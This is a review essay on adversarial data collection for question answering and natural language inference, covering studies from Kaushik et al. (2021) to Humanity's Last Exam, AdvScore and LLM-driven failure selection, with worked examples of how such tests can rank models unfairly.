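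Some of the questions that BERT answered incorrectly were also odd. One of them, "What is Lothal and its ancient location?", combined two questions about an ancient city in India. A typical standard question was how many days the novelist John Boyne took to write a first draft. A few writers ignored an instruction not to ask about the passage as a piece of text, and one asked for the number that was one less than the largest number in the passage. Checkers removed most of these, but some remained.

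A skewed mix can hurt on other tests because a model's overall score is an average over the kinds of question in the test:

overall score = Σ (share of questions of each kind × accuracy on that kind)

Suppose one model, trained on standard questions, answers 80% of date questions and 50% of all others correctly. A second model, trained on questions that fooled a model, has seen fewer date questions and more hard ones, so it answers 60% and 52% correctly. If 13% of a test's questions are about dates, roughly the share of "when" questions in the standard set, the first model scores higher, 53.9% to 53.0%. If only 4% are, as in the set that fooled a model, the second scores higher, 52.3% to 51.2%. Each model does better on the test that resembles its training data, so neither is better in general.

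In principle, a model could learn to answer every kind of question from a skewed set. Kaushik and colleagues pointed out that researchers usually assume each question has one right answer, regardless of where the question came from. If that is true, extra "what" questions don't teach the model anything false about dates. But the model is fine-tuned on only 11,300 examples, and a set with a third as many date questions gives it less practice finding dates.

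The question counts can't explain everything, however. Date questions fell nearly as steeply in the ELECTRA sets, from 223 in the standard set to 157 in the random set and 86 in the fooled set, out of 1,456 each. Yet RoBERTa lost far less by training on these sets. The rise in "what" questions was smaller, from 542 to 641, so the first word of a question may be too crude a measure of what changed.

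The team also sorted 100 questions from each set by type. Among the BERT samples, 7 standard questions, 18 random ones and 11 fooled ones needed numerical reasoning. The team suggested that writers had found a weakness in BERT's handling of numbers. If so, it is a little strange that the fooled set has fewer such questions than the random set, but with samples of 100 the difference could be chance. The ELECTRA samples showed no increase, with 10 in the standard set, 9 in the random set and 8 in the fooled set. RoBERTa still scored 6.6 points higher on DROP, which tests reasoning with numbers, after training on the ELECTRA random set than after the standard one, so the gain probably came from something other than extra practice with numbers.

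### Editing questions instead of writing them

Kaushik and colleagues proposed having writers edit existing questions until the model gets them wrong. If the starting questions have a normal mix of types, the edited ones should stay closer to that mix. A writer given a question about when a bridge opened has to make that question harder rather than switch to a subject the model is bad at. The instructions would need to limit the changes, since a writer could otherwise turn a "when" question into a "what" question. The researchers also hoped that editing would reduce the time and cost of adversarial collection.

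Kaushik and Lipton had already worked with Eduard Hovy on a related method, in which crowdworkers changed a document just enough to make a different label correct, for example by turning a positive film review into a negative one. The result is called counterfactually augmented data. The two versions of a review share most of their words, so a classifier can't tell them apart by associating horror films with bad reviews and has to use the words that changed. Kaushik and colleagues cited this work as evidence that models trained on such data generalize better to new domains.

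In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020), William Huang, Haokun Liu and Samuel Bowman compared training sets of similar size for natural language inference. Models trained on SNLI examples plus edited versions of them generalized no better than models trained only on unedited examples, and were sometimes less robust on difficult tests. One possible reason is that an edited example repeats most of its original, so a set of fixed size covers fewer situations.

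That research didn't directly test the proposal for question answering. Its editors changed text to alter the correct label, not to fool a model, and SNLI's short captions leave less room for variety than Wikipedia passages do. But the proposed remedy would also depend on keeping edits close to the original, to preserve the mix of questions, so it could lose variety in the same way. A fair test would compare edited questions with the same number of newly written ones, and the 2021 study had no editing group.

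## Whether more rounds help, and whether such data makes fair tests

Researchers disagree about whether models learn more from adversarial questions, which people write to fool a model, and about whether tests made of such questions rank models fairly. These issues are separate, since adversarial questions could be poor training data and still make good tests, or the reverse. Kaushik and colleagues tested the first issue for a single round of data collection. Their experiment didn't address the second, because they used adversarial tests only to compare kinds of training data.

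### Twenty rounds instead of one

Wallace and colleagues, including Kiela from the 2021 study, thought one round was too few. If each retraining leads writers to new weaknesses in the model, the data should cover most of what makes the task hard, but only after many rounds.

Running this for years on a full-sized task would have cost too much, so the team shrank the task to natural language inference with two labels (the hypothesis follows from the passage or it doesn't) and ten passages. The passages came from old books on subjects such as sound, yellow fever and Michael Faraday's family. Three groups of crowdworkers wrote hypotheses for 20 rounds. One group had no model, one faced a fixed RoBERTa model, and one faced a RoBERTa model that the team retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 hypotheses per round, or 11,000 in total. In the last round, a worker with no model wrote that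 Faraday's mother was named Margaret. A worker facing the updated model fooled it with "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts."

For the main test, three members of the team and five other researchers wrote 1,000 hypotheses about the same ten passages, without a model in the loop. Standard data produced the most accurate model through the first four rounds. After 20 rounds, however, the model trained on updated-model data scored 84.4% and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on standard data, which implies that the latter scored about 79%. The model trained on fixed-model data also beat the standard-data model by the end, but by less. Human accuracy was 93.2%.

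| | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses that passed checks | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Different word pairs | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other hypothesis | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Accuracy of a model that sees only the hypothesis | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |

The updated-model group did best despite having the fewest usable examples, so dataset size can't explain its lead. The similarity scores fit the team's argument for retraining. Hypotheses aimed at the fixed model resembled one another slightly more than those from the group with no model, while those aimed at the updated model resembled one another least. The 2021 study used only a fixed model, and its adversarial questions drifted toward a narrower mix.

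Some of the advantage of updated-model data may be specific to RoBERTa. When Wallace and colleagues trained a different model, ALBERT, on the three datasets, it scored 83.1% with standard data, 84.6% with fixed-model data and 85.8% with updated-model data. The order was the same as for RoBERTa, but ALBERT made only 16% fewer errors with updated-model data than with standard data.

Adversarial examples also cost about twice as much as standard ones, because workers took longer to write and check them. The team still considered them better value, because more standard data was no longer improving accuracy much.

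The larger limitation is that every test hypothesis was about a passage the model had trained on, with roughly 700 examples per passage. The team also used two outside tests, MNLI and HANS, which tests for reliance on word overlap. All three final models scored about the same on these as the starting model. This is only weak evidence against repeated rounds, because ten passages may be too few to teach a model anything general, and standard data didn't help on these tests either. But it doesn't contradict the 2021 finding on unfamiliar data. More rounds helped on familiar passages in a different task, and Wallace and colleagues called for a similar experiment on question answering.

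### How far repeated rounds can go in theory

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) studied the same process mathematically in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*. In their model, each round starts with a classifier that is wrong on at most a small share ε of the current data. Annotators then find every case in the real task that the classifier gets wrong, and the organizers add these cases to the data as a new part with the same weight as each earlier part. The classifiers from all the rounds vote on the final answer.

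The early gains are easy to derive if the starting data match the real task. The first classifier is wrong on at most ε of cases. Those errors make up half the data in the second round, and the second classifier is wrong on at most ε of the whole, so it is wrong on at most 2ε of that half. Both classifiers are therefore wrong on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of cases. By the same reasoning, the third classifier shares at most 3ε² with the first and 6ε² with the second. A majority vote of the three fails only where at least two of them fail, so

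error of the vote ≤ 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε²

If ε is 2%, three rounds bring the error down to 0.44% or less.

Later rounds have no such guarantee, because each new part of the data shrinks the share of the older ones. With 50 equal parts, each makes up 2% of the data, so a classifier with a target error of 2% could get every example from an early round wrong and still meet the target. Shirali and colleagues proved that, for any number of rounds and any weighting of the parts, there are tasks on which the error can stay at ε²/8 or more.

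That is a worst case, but the error in their simulations on a set of small images and on SNLI also leveled off above zero, even though a perfect score was possible. A design with three rounds nested inside each of three larger steps lowers the error to the order of ε³, but it takes nine rounds of annotation and is harder to organize.

This doesn't mean that Wallace and colleagues should have stopped after three rounds, because each round of their experiment added only 550 hypotheses, whereas a round in the theory reveals every error the model makes.

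The theoretical results are less encouraging when labels are wrong. If a share of cases larger than ε has random labels, no classifier can reliably get those cases right, so annotators keep finding errors on them. Shirali and colleagues proved that such cases can come to make up a substantial part of the collected data. This result formalizes the worry about wrong answers in the 2021 study.

### The case against tests made of failures

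The dispute over evaluation began in the same year as the randomized study. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) agreed with the Dynabench team that standard benchmarks had serious problems, but argued that collecting examples on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a good benchmark.

Their main objections were that a test made only of questions that the model in the loop got wrong leaves out the skills that model already has, even if the task depends on them, and that it can reward models that are "different without being better". A new model could lose the omitted skills without losing points.

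A small example shows how. Suppose a task consists of 1,000 questions. Models A and B each miss 100 of them, 20 in common. Model C misses only 50, all of which A also misses. A test made of A's failures has 100 questions, and the scores are:

| Model | Score on the full task | Score on A's failures |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0% |
| B | 90% | 80% |
| C | 95% | 50% |

C is the best model, but B ranks first on the test. A developer could exploit this by training a new model on text that A wasn't trained on, so that the new model's mistakes are less likely to match A's.

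Bowman and Dahl wanted larger ordinary tests with more careful labels instead. Such tests get expensive as models improve. A few thousand questions are enough to detect a rise in accuracy from 80% to 81%, but detecting a rise from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. They did think occasional contests could be useful, with people trying to fool several systems and the organizers comparing how hard each is to fool. Every system is a target, so none has the advantage of having been left out when the questions were written.

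### What happened when researchers changed the adversary

Bowman then helped test the argument in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021). The team took four existing datasets and used a program to remove the examples that were easy for a chosen model. They did this with each of 18 models as the adversary and scored all 18 on each filtered test.

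Stronger adversaries produced harder tests for nearly all models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% after it was filtered with the strongest adversary (guessing would score about 33%). The ranking of the models also changed with the adversary. Most models fell several places when the adversary came from the same pretrained model, and none rose. Some changes in rank are probably noise, since the scores all lie between 35% and 45%, but noise wouldn't lower models' ranks so consistently when the adversary shares their pretrained model.

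The filtering also favored examples that human annotators had disagreed on, especially when the adversary was strong. Some of these examples may be difficult, some ambiguous and some mislabeled.

This is good evidence about automatic filtering but weaker evidence about human-written questions. Phang and colleagues had only two human-written collections, Adversarial NLI and the questions from *Beat the AI*. Both were harder for all the models, and stronger models still generally did better. RoBERTa, the model in the loop for the last two rounds of Adversarial NLI, scored well below chance on those rounds. Because so few models had been used in the loop, the team drew no firm conclusion about human-written tests. They advised researchers to evaluate a wide range of models and not to judge a test's difficulty by the score of the model it was built against.

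The Dynabench team had anticipated part of the problem. Kiela and colleagues proposed putting several models in the loop and continuing to test on earlier rounds. Using several models should help, though Phang and colleagues pointed out that combining adversaries wouldn't stop a filter from favoring disputed examples. Testing on earlier rounds would show when a model had lost an ability those rounds tested. It wouldn't cover the skills the first model already had, because the first round consists of questions that model got wrong. To cover those skills, a benchmark also needs ordinary questions, and the Dynabench team recommended including them.

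### Screening questions against the best models

The approach spread to tests of much stronger models. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 2,500 public questions in subjects from mathematics to classical ballet. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed, and the organizers offered $500,000 in prizes. Before submitting a question, an expert had to try it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and on two more OpenAI models if it contained no image. A question with a short written answer qualified only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question still qualified if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that went on to human review.

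This is adversarial collection with several models in the loop, but it didn't remove the difficulty that Bowman and Dahl described. On the text-only questions at launch, o1, which had helped screen the questions, scored 7.8%, and o3-mini, which had not, scored 13.4%. o3-mini may have been better at the questions, or it may just have made different mistakes, and we can't tell which from these scores. Phan and colleagues acknowledged that the low scores were partly by design and warned against reading much into small changes near zero.

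Screening also raises the share of questions with a wrong answer key, as selecting questions that fooled a model may have done in the 2021 study. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and all of these passed the screening, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers, or 16%. Reviewers could catch some of them, but the organizers didn't expect them to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

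In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. Phan and colleagues ran their own audits, in which several experts reviewed each question and its author could reply. They estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% would have been 25% if they had counted every question to which even one reviewer objected, so the counting rule may explain much of the gap between their estimate and FutureHouse's. Disagreement doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, but if 15% of the answers were wrong, a perfect model would score only about 85%, which matters as scores rise.

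Scores rose quickly after launch. *ReThinker* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning, reports about 25.4% for xAI's Grok 4, compared with about 3% for Grok 2 at launch. Neither model was used to screen the questions, so most of that rise should be real improvement. Grok 4 dates from 2025, and models have improved a good deal since, so the best ones can now do better. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a version with regular corrections and new questions, for use once models approach the limit of the original.

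### Checking whether a test is still adversarial

A test that fooled models in 2020 may be easy for them a few years later, and a test that models fail may be just as hard for people. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, proposed a score that checks for both. It uses a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of everyone who answers, whether person or model, together with the difficulty of each question:

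chance of a correct answer = σ(γ × (skill − difficulty))

Here σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and γ measures how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker answerers. If skill equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. An ambiguous question has a γ near zero, because skill doesn't help much in answering it.

The score for a question, AdvScore, is

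AdvScore = margin / (1 + disagreement) × (1 + discrimination)

The margin is the chance that a skilled person answers correctly minus the chance that a skilled model does. Disagreement measures how much the most skilled people vary in their chance of answering correctly, and it lowers the score of questions that may be ambiguous. Discrimination, calculated from γ, raises the score of questions that separate skill levels well. A negative result means the question is easier for models than for people.

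Sung and colleagues applied this to four adversarial datasets, using 9,347 human responses and answers from ten models released by 2024:

| Dataset | Margin | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|
| AdvQA (the team's own trivia questions) | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe (quiz questions) | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| FM2 (fact-checking claims) | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle (two-step questions) | −0.12 | −0.21 |

FM2 and Bamboogle were easier for models than for people from 2022 on. TrickMe had the highest score in 2020 and then fell sharply. AdvQA did best, but the comparison isn't entirely even because its human answers came partly from teams of trivia experts, while Bamboogle's came from crowdworkers, one of whom answered "No idea" when asked who directed the highest-grossing film. The score also doesn't measure whether a test covers the whole task, so it addresses only part of Bowman and Dahl's criticism.

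Researchers still use this way of writing questions. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, used it for a trivia tournament in which people teamed up with AI agents. The 16 agents' accuracy on the questions ranged from 30% to 80%.

### Choosing which failures to train on

On the training side, an August 2026 paper replaced the human writers with language models. Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Fail On*, started from the idea that some failures teach a model more than others. One language model writes new hypotheses, and the system keeps those that a small RoBERTa model gets wrong. Three other language models check the labels, and the system discards any example on which they don't all agree with the intended label. It then groups the remaining failures by type, and a selection program learns which groups to use for the next round of training. The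 program's reward is

reward = gain on hard examples − a × loss on ordinary examples − b × share of the data budget used

where a and b set how much the two penalties count. The second term penalizes the kind of loss that Kaushik and colleagues had found.

RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.6% on SNLI, from 75.0% to 81.0% on Adversarial NLI and from 54.7% to 72.0% on MNLI. A version without the checking and guided selection still reached 91.7%, 78.9% and 70.0%, so much of the gain didn't depend on them. The starting score on MNLI is a little odd, because Phang and colleagues got 86.1% from a RoBERTa model of the same size by training it on MNLI's own ordinary examples. The starting score of 75.0% on Adversarial NLI is also hard to explain, since most of their models did no better than chance on its later rounds after training on SNLI and MNLI.

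This work doesn't repeat the randomized comparison with current language models. It has no human writers to assign at random, and no matching set of hypotheses from the same language model that were chosen without regard to whether they fooled RoBERTa. The closest successor to the 2021 study is still the small experiment in *Models in the Loop*, from later that year.

Repeating the full study would be expensive. At the 1.86% success rate in *Models in the Loop*, writers would need about 609,000 attempts to produce as many fooling questions as the 2021 study had in its BERT set. At the 2021 study's base pay, those attempts would cost about $91,000 for one group of writers, nearly twice the cost of the entire original study. Writers would probably succeed even less often against a current model.
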